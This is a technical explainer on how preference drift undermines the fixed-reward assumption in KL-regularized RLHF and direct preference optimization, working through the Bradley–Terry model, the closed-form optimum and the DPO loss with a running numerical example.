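# The fixed-reward assumption in KL-regularized RLHF and direct preference optimization

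## Preference labels, rewards and what it means for them to drift

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a pretrained language model on people's judgements of its responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) as a simpler alternative that aims at the same result without reinforcement learning. Both methods model people's choices between responses using numerical scores, or rewards. In their standard form, both also assume that a single unchanging reward function lies behind all the choices.

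However, people change their minds, and months or years can pass between when someone compares two responses and when a user tries the finished model. If preferences change in that time, training optimizes for the old ones. How much harm this does, and which steps of the two methods fail, depends on their mathematics, which starts with a single comparison.

### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

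To collect a preference comparison, a developer takes a prompt x, samples two responses to it from the model, and asks a labeller which is better. Each training example consists of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues note that people often find it easier to make such relative judgements than to write expert answers themselves.

A choice is only a yes or a no, and training needs something finer. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. It gives each response y to a prompt x a reward r(x, y) and sets the probability that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ at

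P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 4 gives 98%. The difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds, so a lead of 4 means odds of about 55 to 1.

Only the difference between the two responses' rewards enters the formula. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no probability, so the absolute level of a reward cannot be determined from comparisons. Under the model, when one response's reward is higher by 1, labellers still pick the other response 27% of the time, and not necessarily by mistake. A reward in this sense is the score that best accounts for the choices, rather than a direct measurement of anyone's satisfaction.

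### KL divergence and the two training routes

A policy, written π(y | x), is the probability with which a model gives response y to prompt x. Training starts from a reference policy, π_ref, usually the model as it stands after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Developers want more reward than the reference policy earns, but they do not want the model to abandon everything it learned before. They therefore charge it for moving away, and they measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

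D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

The KL divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the new policy, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response is under the new policy than under the reference policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses and the reference policy gives each of them half the time. If the new policy gives them 90% and 10% of the time, its divergence from the reference policy is 0.37. Swapping the two policies in the formula gives 0.51, so their order matters and KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense.

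RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E stands for the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses, and β sets the price of departure. For the 90/10 policy, β = 1 subtracts 0.37 from the average reward and β = 0.1 subtracts only 0.037, so a small β lets the reward move the policy further. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the learned reward is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on post-training, speaks of a penalty for "drifting" from the reference model. That drift is a movement of the policy. Preference drift, the subject here, is a movement of the reward.

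Developers can optimize this objective in two ways. In the older one, which Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, presents as the basic pipeline, they first fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. They choose the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable, which is equivalent to minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)). If the network already puts one response ahead by 4, a label that agrees adds 0.02 to this loss and a label that disagrees adds 4.02, so the contradicting label has a much larger effect on the fit. The language model then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of those that score well after the penalty. In this standard sequence, the reward model no longer learns during the second stage, so the policy learns to satisfy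 the preferences the labellers had when they made their choices.

DPO removes the separate reward model. The KL-regularized objective has a known best policy for any given reward, proportional to π_ref times exp(r/β). DPO inverts this relation to express the reward in terms of the policy, then adjusts the policy until the implied rewards make the recorded choices probable. The developer needs only the comparisons and an ordinary classification loss, but the labels are just as old as they would be when training a separate reward model.

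### Preference labels beside checked answers

Preference labels are now one of several sources of reward in post-training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the response, for instance by comparing a mathematical result with the known one or by running the model's code against tests. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Mellum2 was trained with RLVR rather than RLHF because every prompt in the training set allowed an unambiguous check, which avoided the need for a reward model and the noise it would add. In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team (2026) post-trained six open models mainly with verifiers and supervised fine-tuning. The team used preference pairs only in a brief stage that stopped two of the smaller models from repeating themselves, and it mined those pairs from the models' own looping outputs.

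RLHF and RLVR share the same optimization problem and differ only in where the reward comes from (Fan, 2026, *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*). But the correct answer to a sum does not depend on the year or on who is asking. The checks used in RLVR can become outdated, for example when a software library changes and the old tests no longer apply, but a shift in opinion does not make them outdated.

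Many qualities of a response have no such check, such as whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is too stiff. Developers still use preferences for these, including in recent large models.

- The developers of *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) score logic, instruction following and code with rule-based checkers. For tasks without a verifiable answer they use a reward model trained on curated preference pairs.
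- NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes one reinforcement learning stage that sends each sample either to a verifier or to a reward model. For chat, the team also trained a specialized model mainly by RLHF, on a blend similar to that of an earlier Nemotron with newly collected preference data added. In all likelihood, then, labels of different ages went into one training run.
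- Anthropic, in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, reports that it engages crowd workers for "preference selection", among other tasks.

A preference pair does not always record a person's choice. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the DPO stage of the open model Olmo 3 uses 125,000 pairs in which a large model's response is labeled as preferred and a much smaller model's as rejected. This rule is fixed, but users' preferences can change, so these pairs may go out of date too.

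### Rewards that change with time

The three-part record of a comparison contains no date. Rafailov and colleagues assume a static dataset drawn from one distribution of preferences, and Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning, describe traditional RLHF in similar terms, as a single pass over a static preference dataset. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, drop the assumption. They attach a time t to each comparison and let the reward depend on it:

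P_t(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r_t(x, y₁) − r_t(x, y₂)).

Here r_t denotes the scores that explain people's preferences at time t. T is the time of deployment, so r_T is the reward that matters to users, while the labels come from earlier times. (Son and colleagues write τ where this text has β.) Treating deployment as one moment is a simplification, since a model may be used for a year and r_t may change each month.

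Preference drift is a change in r_t over time. The change matters only if it widens, narrows or reverses the gap in reward between responses to the same prompt. If people become stricter and mark down every response to a prompt by the same amount, the gaps stay the same, and so do people's choices and the best policy.

Researchers make few assumptions about how quickly preferences change. Son and colleagues only put an upper bound on the total change in the reward, so it can change suddenly or gradually. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model gradual change as small random steps, as with an ageing population, and sudden change as rare large shocks, as after a technological breakthrough. Both groups simulate the change, so a developer cannot use their results to determine how quickly the preferences behind a particular dataset are changing.

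The calculations from here on use one small example. A single prompt has two possible responses, A and B. A might be a long answer full of caveats and B a short, direct one. The reference policy is uniform, so it produces each response half the time, and β = 1. The rewards change as follows.

| | When labellers compare A and B | At deployment (T) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of A minus reward of B | 4 | −1 |
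| Probability that a person prefers A | 98.2% | 26.9% |

The figures are invented, and the reversal is large so that its effects are easy to see. The two preferences also differ in strength, since the old one is nearly unanimous and the new one is a clear but modest majority for B.

### Four changes that are easy to confuse

The most direct cause of a change like the one in the table is that the same people start to want something different. Son and colleagues mention new information and social influence as causes. The prompt can stay the same while preferences change. For example, someone who asks who holds a public office wants a different answer after an election replaces the officeholder, so the reward for the old answer drops suddenly.

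A change in the pool of labellers can produce the same figures. Suppose one group prefers A 98.2% of the time and another prefers it 26.9% of the time, and neither rate changes. If a contractor replaces the first group with the second, the labels shift exactly as in the table, although nobody has changed their mind. Son and colleagues also count this as a source of drift, and formally it is, because the r_t behind the labels describes whoever is answering at time t. The difference matters to developers because the newest labels are the best guide to what people want now if the same people have changed their minds, but after a change of pool they are better only if the new group resembles the users more closely than the old one did.

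The prompt distribution, meaning how often each prompt occurs, can change while preferences stay the same. Users may ask for more computer code and fewer poems this year, for example, without any change in the reward of each response to each prompt. Summary figures can still wrongly suggest that preferences have changed. If people like short answers to coding questions and long ones to history questions, the overall share of labels favouring short answers rises with the share of coding questions. Comparing the same prompts at both dates avoids this error. Son and colleagues exclude this kind of change from their analysis by holding the prompt distribution fixed, along with the reference policy.

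Label noise is variation in the labels while the reward stays fixed. With a reward gap of 4 in favour of A, about 18 labellers in 1,000 will choose B, and a second batch of 1,000 might give 14 or 23. If carelessness also flips one label in ten at random, the share for A falls from 98.2% to 88.6%, and a Bradley–Terry fit to those labels returns a gap of about 2. Random flips can therefore look like a weakening preference, but they can't look like a reversal unless they affect more than half of all labels, because below that rate they only pull the share towards 50%.

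Conversely, Son and colleagues warn that drift can appear as label noise. A method that allows only one reward per response must attribute any contradiction between old and new labels to chance. In the running example, only r_t changes, while the labellers, the prompt and the rate of careless errors stay the same.

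## Solving the KL-regularized objective for its optimal policy

The best policy under the KL-regularized objective is proportional to π_ref times exp(r/β), which we can derive in a few lines of algebra. With this formula, we can calculate how far the best policy moves when the reward changes, as it does in the running example.

### Deriving the optimum

Rafailov and colleagues derive the optimum for a policy that can take any probabilities at all, without the limits of a particular neural network. Such a policy can change its answers to one prompt without affecting its answers to any other, so each prompt is a separate problem. For a single prompt x, the quantity to maximize is

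J(π) = Σ_y π(y | x) [r(x, y) − β log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))].

The reward r is the same number as β log exp(r/β), so it can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β))].

This would be −β times a KL divergence if the expression under π(y | x) were a probability distribution. It isn't one yet, because its values over all responses do not add up to 1. Their total is

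Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β),

and dividing by that total gives a proper distribution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Now replace π_ref exp(r/β) by Z(x) π* in the objective. The logarithm splits in two, and the part with Z(x) comes out of the sum because the policy's probabilities add up to 1:

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β D_KL(π ‖ π*).

The policy has no influence on the first term. The second can only lower the total, since a KL divergence is never negative. To see why, note that log u is at most u − 1 for any positive number u, with equality only at u = 1. Setting u = π*/π gives

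−D_KL(π ‖ π*) = Σ_y π log (π*/π) ≤ Σ_y π (π*/π − 1) ≤ 0,

because the π* terms add up to at most 1 and the π terms to exactly 1. The divergence is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the one best policy, the closed-form optimum, and its score is β log Z(x).

Fan derives the same formula with calculus. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to 1, shows that every response must have the same value of r − β log(π/π_ref), which is its reward minus a penalty for making it more likely than it is under π_ref. If one response had a higher value than another, moving some probability from the other to it would increase the objective. The objective is strictly concave, so this solution is its only maximum.

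In the running example, let A have reward 4 and B reward 0 when the labellers choose. With β = 1 and the uniform reference policy, Z = 0.5 × exp(4) + 0.5 × exp(0) = 27.8. A contributes 27.3 of that total, so the optimal policy gives A with probability 0.982. The KL term subtracts 0.675 from A's reward, because A is more likely than under the reference policy, and adds 3.325 to B's, because B is less likely. Both net values are therefore 3.325, or log 27.8, as they should be.

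### The partition function

Z(x) is called the partition function, a term from statistical physics. It is the average of exp(r/β) over responses sampled from the reference policy. It depends on the prompt, the reference policy, the reward and β, but not on the policy being trained.

Z(x) can be calculated in one line when there are only two possible responses, but calculating it for a language model is infeasible because the sum runs over every possible response. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had a model write 24-token continuations from a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10^113 different continuations. They estimated the optimal policy's expected reward by sampling many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by exp(r/β). Even this took too much computation when the optimal policy was far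 from the reference model, because hardly any samples then resembled what the optimal policy would write.

The best attainable score, β log Z(x), lies between the reference policy's average reward and the highest available reward, which are 2 and 4 in the example. The score approaches the average when β is very large, because the policy can barely move away from the reference. It approaches the highest reward when β is very small, because the penalty for moving almost disappears. At β = 1 it is 3.325. If there are infinitely many possible responses, Z(x) can also be infinite, and then the formula defines no policy. Fan rules this out by assuming that rewards have an upper limit.

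### How far other policies fall short

Subtracting the score of any policy from the best score gives

J(π*) − J(π) = β D_KL(π ‖ π*).

This equation holds exactly for every policy, including ones far from the optimum. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) lists it as a "standard fact". The numbers below are for the old reward in the example.

| Policy | Average reward | KL charge | Score | Shortfall |
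|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum (A 98.2%) | 3.928 | 0.603 | 3.325 | 0 |
| Always A | 4 | 0.693 | 3.307 | 0.018 |
| Reference policy (A 50%) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.325 |
| Always B | 0 | 0.693 | −0.693 | 4.018 |

The divergence averages over the responses of π, so it is largest when π often gives responses that the optimum rarely gives. A policy that always answers A is nearly as good as the optimum, although it never produces B.

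A language model writes a response token by token, and the shortfall can be split up the same way. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) proves more generally that, for decisions made in several steps, the shortfall is β times the sum of the KL divergences at each step, averaged over the states the policy itself reaches. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) choose which comparisons to pay labellers for according to how much they are likely to reduce a DPO-trained policy's shortfall. They measure that shortfall under one true reward. If it is measured under the deployment reward instead, the same identity gives the loss caused by drift, as a later section shows.

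Real training runs do not usually reach π*. Fan points out that common algorithms optimize approximations of the objective, and that a network may be unable to represent the optimum. By the identity, the best policy such a network can represent is the one closest to π* in this KL divergence. Ziegler and colleagues measured the remaining gap in an experiment with a known reward, the output of a sentiment classifier. After 2 million continuations, the policy's reward was still significantly below the estimated optimum, and more training closed most of the gap.

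*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it, and either step can fail without the other. Preference drift makes the target wrong, so more training does not help. In the example, training on the old reward moves the model from giving A half the time towards giving it 98.2% of the time, while the optimum for current users gives A 26.9% of the time. Stopping early would have left the model closer to that optimum.

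### Where the formula comes from

The exponential form predates language-model training. *Relative Entropy Policy Search* (Peters, Mülling and Altün, 2010) presents a way for a learning agent to improve without losing what it learned from past data. The method limits the relative entropy, or KL divergence, between the data already observed and the data the new policy would generate. The best policy under that limit is the old distribution multiplied by the exponential of a learning signal and renormalized. The signal includes both immediate and expected future reward, and the limit determines the number that plays the role of β. The paper already assumed a fixed reward, because its setting was a stationary Markov decision process, in which the rewards and the environment's dynamics never change.

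Ziegler and colleagues brought the penalty into RLHF, following work by Jaques and colleagues from 2017 and 2019 that had used it with other rewards. They wrote down the closed-form optimum for their known sentiment reward. The penalty was meant to keep the reward model accurate. Because their labellers judged only the style of a continuation, it was also meant to keep the text coherent and on topic by holding the policy close to the reference model. The reference policy can therefore carry requirements that no labeller scored, and these can go out of date too.

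Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, Z(x) is the normalizing constant and π* is the posterior. The penalty belongs in the objective because it supplies the prior, without which the policy would collapse onto the highest-scoring response even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same equivalence for agents, where the prior and posterior are distributions over whole sequences of events instead of single answers.

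The Bayesian reading suggests that when people's reward drifts, the factor for the old reward stays in the posterior and has to be divided out. This differs from learning about a fixed fact, where old evidence stays valid and new evidence adds to it.

### What has to stay fixed

The formula takes a reference policy, a value of β and a reward function. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) states that the reference policy and β stay the same throughout learning. According to Han and colleagues, the standard assumption is that the reward is "fixed but unknown". That phrase covers three conditions, which enter the derivation at different places.

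- **Constant in time.** The algebra treats the reward as it stands at one moment. The reward behind the labels has an optimum and so does r_T, and both formulas are correct. The mistake comes from training towards the optimum for the first and deploying it under the second.
- **The same for every label.** The formula has room for a single number r(x, y). If different labels reflect different rewards, a fitting procedure must turn them into one before the formula applies, and the formula gives no guidance on how.
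- **Not a function of π.** The derivation treats β log Z(x) as a constant. If the policy changes the reward, it changes Z(x) as well, and the policy with zero divergence from π* need not be the best one. A later section takes up such rewards.

The KL penalty depends on the policy, and Korbak and colleagues show that one can fold it into a modified reward, r + β(log π_ref − log π). This does not violate the last condition, which applies to r itself, because the derivation already accounts for exactly how the penalty varies with π.

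The reward may also differ from prompt to prompt. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a person who preferred a neutral restatement for a post about wedding invitations and a fuller narrative for one about an insurance claim. A single profile of that person's taste would be wrong about one of these posts. The formula can handle this case because r(x, y) and Z(x) have separate values for each prompt, but it would have difficulty if the same person judged the same two summaries differently a year later.

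β is not always constant in practice. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted it during training to hold the divergence near a target. The optimum then moves with β even though nobody's preferences have changed, so a comparison of two models trained in this way cannot attribute the whole difference between them to the reward.

The reference policy also limits what the optimal policy can produce. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a response with zero probability under the reference policy also has zero probability under the optimum, whatever its reward. Language models rarely assign an exact zero, but a tiny probability has nearly the same effect. If people come to want a response that the reference policy gives one time in a million, then with β = 1 its reward must exceed that of the alternatives by almost 14 before the optimum gives it half the time. When users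 want something truly new, fresh labels may therefore help little until the developer also changes the reference policy.

### How a change in reward moves the optimum

Let Δ(x, y) be the change in the reward of response y to prompt x, so that the new reward is r + Δ. If Δ is the same for every response to a prompt, the optimal policy doesn't change, because the factor exp(Δ/β) appears in both the numerator of the formula and Z(x) and cancels. Rafailov and colleagues prove this for any Δ that depends only on the prompt. Every policy's score, including the best attainable one, changes by Δ, so each policy's shortfall from the best score stays the same.

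For changes that do affect the optimum, it helps to compare two responses directly. Dividing π*(A) by π*(B) removes Z(x), and taking logarithms gives

log [π*(A) / π*(B)] = log [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] + (r(A) − r(B))/β.

The left side is the log-odds of A against B, so changing the reward difference by some amount changes the log-odds by that amount divided by β. In the example, the reward difference falls from 4 to −1. At β = 1, the log-odds also fall from 4 to −1, and the probability of A falls from 0.982 to 0.269.

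These are also the shares of people who prefer A at the two dates, but only because of how the example is set up. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that with β = 1 the optimum reproduces the preference probabilities if the reference policy is uniform, and notes that a real language model is practically never uniform. If the reference policy gave A only 20% of the time, the optimum would give A 93.2% of the time under the old reward and 8.4% under the new one. The log-odds of A would still fall by 5.

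Other values of β, with the uniform reference policy again, give these results.

| β | Change in log-odds | A under the old reward | A under the new reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2.5 | 88.1% | 37.8% |
| 1 | −5 | 98.2% | 26.9% |
| 0.5 | −10 | 99.97% | 11.9% |
| 0.1 | −50 | over 99.99% | 0.005% |

A small β magnifies drift because the same change in reward moves the log-odds further. Whether users see a bigger change depends on whether the order of the responses reverses. If A's reward advantage narrows from 4 to 3, the probability of A falls from 88.1% to 81.8% at β = 2 and from 98.2% to 95.3% at β = 1, but stays above 99.99% at β = 0.1. With a small β, the optimal policy barely changes when a preference weakens, but switches almost completely to the other response when the preference reverses.

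*RLVF* (2024) confirms the role of the exponent 1/β when the reward is the log-ratio of two policies and the less desirable one is the reference. The optimum equals the more desirable policy at β = 1 and overshoots it at smaller β. If the more desirable policy doubles the odds of a response relative to the reference, the optimum quadruples them at β = 0.5 and multiplies them by about 1,000 at β = 0.1.

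The optimal policy depends on the reward r and β only through r/β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model to a variance of 1 and used β = 0.1 for summaries of news articles and β = 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. Changing the difference in reward between two summaries by one standard deviation changes their relative odds under the optimal policy by a factor of about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 3 × 10^14 at β = 0.03. Trained policies would probably change less, since they do not reach the optimum, but small changes in preference are clearly not negligible at these settings.

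### Updating an old optimum

The formula for the new reward contains π_ref exp(r/β) exp(Δ/β), and its first two factors are the old optimum up to a constant. Hence

π*_new(y | x) = π*_old(y | x) exp(Δ(x, y)/β) / Σ_y′ π*_old(y′ | x) exp(Δ(x, y′)/β).

When the reward changes by Δ, we can get the new optimal policy by multiplying the old one by exp(Δ/β) and renormalizing. In the example, if we attribute the whole change to A, Δ is −5 for A and 0 for B. Multiplying 0.982 by exp(−5) gives 0.0066, B keeps its 0.0180, and A's share of the total is again 0.269.

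The rule needs neither the old reward nor the original reference policy. Researchers in robotics and control use a version of it for multi-step decisions, called residual Q-learning. *Residual Policy Gradient* (2025) describes its purpose as customizing an existing policy when the original reward is unknown. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) applies it to policies that an emergency stop can interrupt. Each stop adds a reward of −1, and the method updates the policy using only these penalties.

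Fresh preference labels reveal the new reward, but the rule requires the change in reward, so a developer must first subtract the old reward. Developers can easily skip this step when they use last year's model as the reference policy for this year's training. In the example, skipping it means adding the new reward difference of −1 to the old optimum's log-odds of 4. The result is log-odds of 3, so the model still gives A 95.3% of the time because the reference policy retains the old preference.

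Repeating the procedure does not fix the problem. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) warns, for image-generating models, that repeatedly updating the reference can make the reward's effect accumulate. If the developer in the example uses each new model as the next reference policy, every round lowers the log-odds by another 1. The fifth round happens to bring A to the correct 26.9%, but the sixth lowers it to 11.9%, even though users' preferences have not changed.

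## Deriving the DPO loss and finding the steps that need a single reward

DPO's derivation starts from the closed-form optimum. Only the last step, which replaces that optimum with one trainable policy, requires all the labels to come from the same reward.

### From the optimum to the loss

Taking logarithms of the closed-form optimum gives

log π*(y | x) = log π_ref(y | x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x),

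and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. For the old preference in the running example, it is 0.675 for A and −3.325 for B. Adding β log Z(x), which is 3.325, gives the original rewards of 4 and 0.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability, then every reward function has exactly one policy whose implicit reward matches it up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. Searching over policies instead of rewards therefore rules out no pattern of Bradley–Terry preferences.

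Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels in the reward difference that the Bradley–Terry model uses:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(β log [π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log [π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)]).

This removes Z(x), the sum over all possible responses, which is infeasible to compute. Z(x) would not cancel if labellers compared answers to two different prompts, because its value depends on the prompt.

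Up to here, π* is the unknown optimum for people's reward. The last step replaces it with π_θ, a network with trainable weights θ, and looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. Writing y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one, the DPO loss is

L(θ) = −E log σ(β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]),

where E is the average over the recorded comparisons. Each comparison requires four log-probabilities, one for each response under each of the two models. Training usually starts with π_θ equal to π_ref, where the loss is log 2, or 0.69, on every label. With many old labels from the example, the average loss falls to 0.09 as the policy approaches 98.2% for A. It can't reach zero, because 1.8% of those labels favour B.

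### What each label does to the policy

For each comparison, a training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the push is proportional to β and to the weight

w = σ(implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w).

This is the probability, according to the current implicit reward, of the choice that the labeller did not make. It is 0.5 at the start and shrinks as the policy comes to agree with the label. (Anyone implementing the gradient by hand should know that the appendix of the DPO paper prints the weight with its sign reversed. The paper's main text has it right.)

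When the gap in implicit reward reaches 4, a label for A has weight 0.018 and a label for B has weight 0.982. Of 1,000 old labels, 982 push the policy towards A and 18 push it towards B. Each group has a total weight of about 17.7, so the policy stops changing.

If a current user adds one label for B, that label also gets weight 0.982, about 55 times the weight of a label for A. A careless labeller's mistaken label for B would get the same weight, because the weight depends on how strongly the label contradicts the policy, not on when or why someone gave it.

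The loss also depends only on the gap between the two responses. Lambert points out in *Lecture 6* that the probability of the preferred response can fall during training if the rejected one falls faster. This cannot happen when A and B are the only possible responses, but in a real model the lost probability goes to other responses, which labellers may never have seen.

### Repeating the derivation with a time index

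Now let each comparison have a date t and a reward r_t. As Son and colleagues note, each date then has its own optimal policy:

π*_t(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r_t(x, y)/β) / Z_t(x).

The partition function needs the index too. In the example, if A's reward falls to −1 while B's stays at 0, it drops from 27.8 to 0.68. Solving for the reward works as before:

r_t(x, y) = β log [π*_t(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z_t(x).

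A labeller judges both responses at the same time, so Z_t(x) still cancels within the comparison:

P_t(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(β log [π*_t(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log [π*_t(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)]).

This equation is correct for every time t. To get the likelihood of the whole dataset, we multiply these probabilities, one for each label. The factor for a label from time t contains π*_t, but DPO uses the same π_θ in every factor.

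| Step | Does it hold when r_t changes? |
|---|---|
| Write down the optimum | Yes, with one optimum for each date |
| Solve for the reward | Yes, with one Z_t for each date |
| Substitute into Bradley–Terry and cancel Z_t | Yes, because both responses have the same date |
| Use one trainable policy for all labels | Only if r_t changes by no more than a constant per prompt |

The true probability of getting one old label for A and one new label for B is 0.982 × 0.731, or 0.72. A single policy implies a single probability p that a labeller prefers A, so it assigns this pair a probability of p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25. A larger network or longer training can't raise this limit, because the policy implies the same reward gap for both labels, when the true gap is 4 for the old label and −1 for the new one.

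If all the labels come from the same old date, every step of the derivation holds. The policy is out of date, but its loss on held-out labels from that date will look fine. When labels from several dates are pooled, the loss is based on a wrong model of how people produced them.

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) find the same failure when the labels come from several types of user instead of several dates. Each type has its own reward, and the goal is a policy that maximizes the average reward across types. The log-ratios of that policy give the average difference in reward between two responses. But the labels depend on the average of the types' choice probabilities, and applying the logistic function to the average reward difference does not give that average probability. With equal numbers of old and new labels in the running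 example, the average reward difference is 1.5, which would imply that 81.8% of labels favour A, but only 62.5% do.

Dates are easier to handle than user types in one respect, because a developer can store a timestamp with each label but often doesn't know what type of user gave it. But averaging across dates, unlike averaging across types of current users, would count preferences that people no longer have. Son and colleagues therefore aim only for the optimum at T and give older labels less weight in the loss, as a later section examines.

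### Where two-stage RLHF makes the same assumption

In two-stage RLHF, the reward model takes a prompt and a response as input, but not a date. Fitting it to pooled labels uses one reward in place of many, just as DPO uses one policy in place of many. The reinforcement learning stage adds no further error of this kind, because it only optimizes the policy for the reward it is given.

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write DPO as a two-level problem, which shows how close it is to RLHF. The outer level finds the reward that makes the labels most probable. The inner level finds the best policy for that reward, which it treats as fixed. RLHF solves the two problems one after the other, while DPO uses the closed-form optimum to solve them together. Neither method has a time index in the outer level, so neither has a statistical advantage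 when preferences drift.

The practical differences are larger. A developer with a separate reward model can test it on recent comparisons, refit it if it ranks them badly, and then train a new policy from the original reference policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that RLHF's reward becomes dynamic when developers keep collecting preferences and retraining the reward model. If the developer also keeps the old reward model, and both models use the same scale, the difference between their scores estimates the change in reward, which the developer needs to update an old optimum.

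Lambert calls the optimal policy and the reward model "two views of the same object". DPO stores that object in one set of weights. A developer can still inspect the reward by calculating log-ratios on recent comparisons, and the code that Rafailov and colleagues published returns these values along with the loss. But there are three complications.

- The calculation needs the reference policy and the value of β. A policy that gives A 98.2% of the time implies a gap of 4 if the reference is uniform and β = 1, but a gap of only 0.4 if β = 0.1.
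- Later training changes the log-ratios. If the developer goes on to train the model on mathematics or code, its implicit reward no longer reflects the preference labels alone.
- Correcting the reward means retraining the policy. The developer can't refit the reward, check it against current opinion and only then decide whether to change the model.

DPO can also learn an old preference more strongly than the labellers held it. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) analyses the case where every label for a pair agrees. The Bradley–Terry fit is then best at an infinite reward gap, so DPO pushes the rejected response towards zero probability whatever the value of β. The labels can all agree even when the population isn't unanimous. In the running example, 50 old labels would all favour A about 40% of the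 time.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed the effect in a small simulation with three responses and one label for each pair, where the labels put the responses in a consistent order. At every β they tried, DPO converged to always giving the top response. They argue that RLHF suffers less in practice because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its scores finite, so the KL penalty still has some influence.

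### The objection that DPO is only a classifier

One could object that DPO doesn't need any of these assumptions. The loss is ordinary logistic regression on pairs of responses, and the reward appears only in the derivation. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) develop this view in *Generalized Preference Optimization*. They make no assumption about where the preferences come from, and treat the gap in log-ratios as a classifier's prediction of which response the labeller preferred. DPO applies a logistic loss to that prediction, and other well-known classification losses produce other training methods. *DPO Unchained* (2025) goes further and argues that such an algorithm need not be justified by any specific model of human choice.

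This describes the algorithm correctly, and the code will run on old, mixed or random labels. But a good classifier only predicts the labels, and developers want a policy whose responses people like. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out that DPO has no theoretical guarantee on how a decrease in the loss increases the expected reward. The derivation connects the labels to the reward, so it matters how much of it still holds without a shared reward.

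Quite a lot does. Tang and colleagues show that the policy with the lowest possible loss is the KL-regularized optimum for the reward that best fits the same labels. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove this for DPO even when no Bradley–Terry reward could have produced the labels, as long as a best-fitting reward exists and is finite. On pooled labels, then, DPO and two-stage RLHF still have the same ideal solution. (This assumes a policy that can take any probabilities, which matters in the next section.)

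However, the best-fitting reward may not be anyone's actual reward. DPO solves the RLHF problem for the people who labeled the data only if they share one reward, and for current users only if that reward is also r_T, up to a constant per prompt. A developer who drops the assumption can still use DPO but can no longer claim that it solves the RLHF problem for these people.

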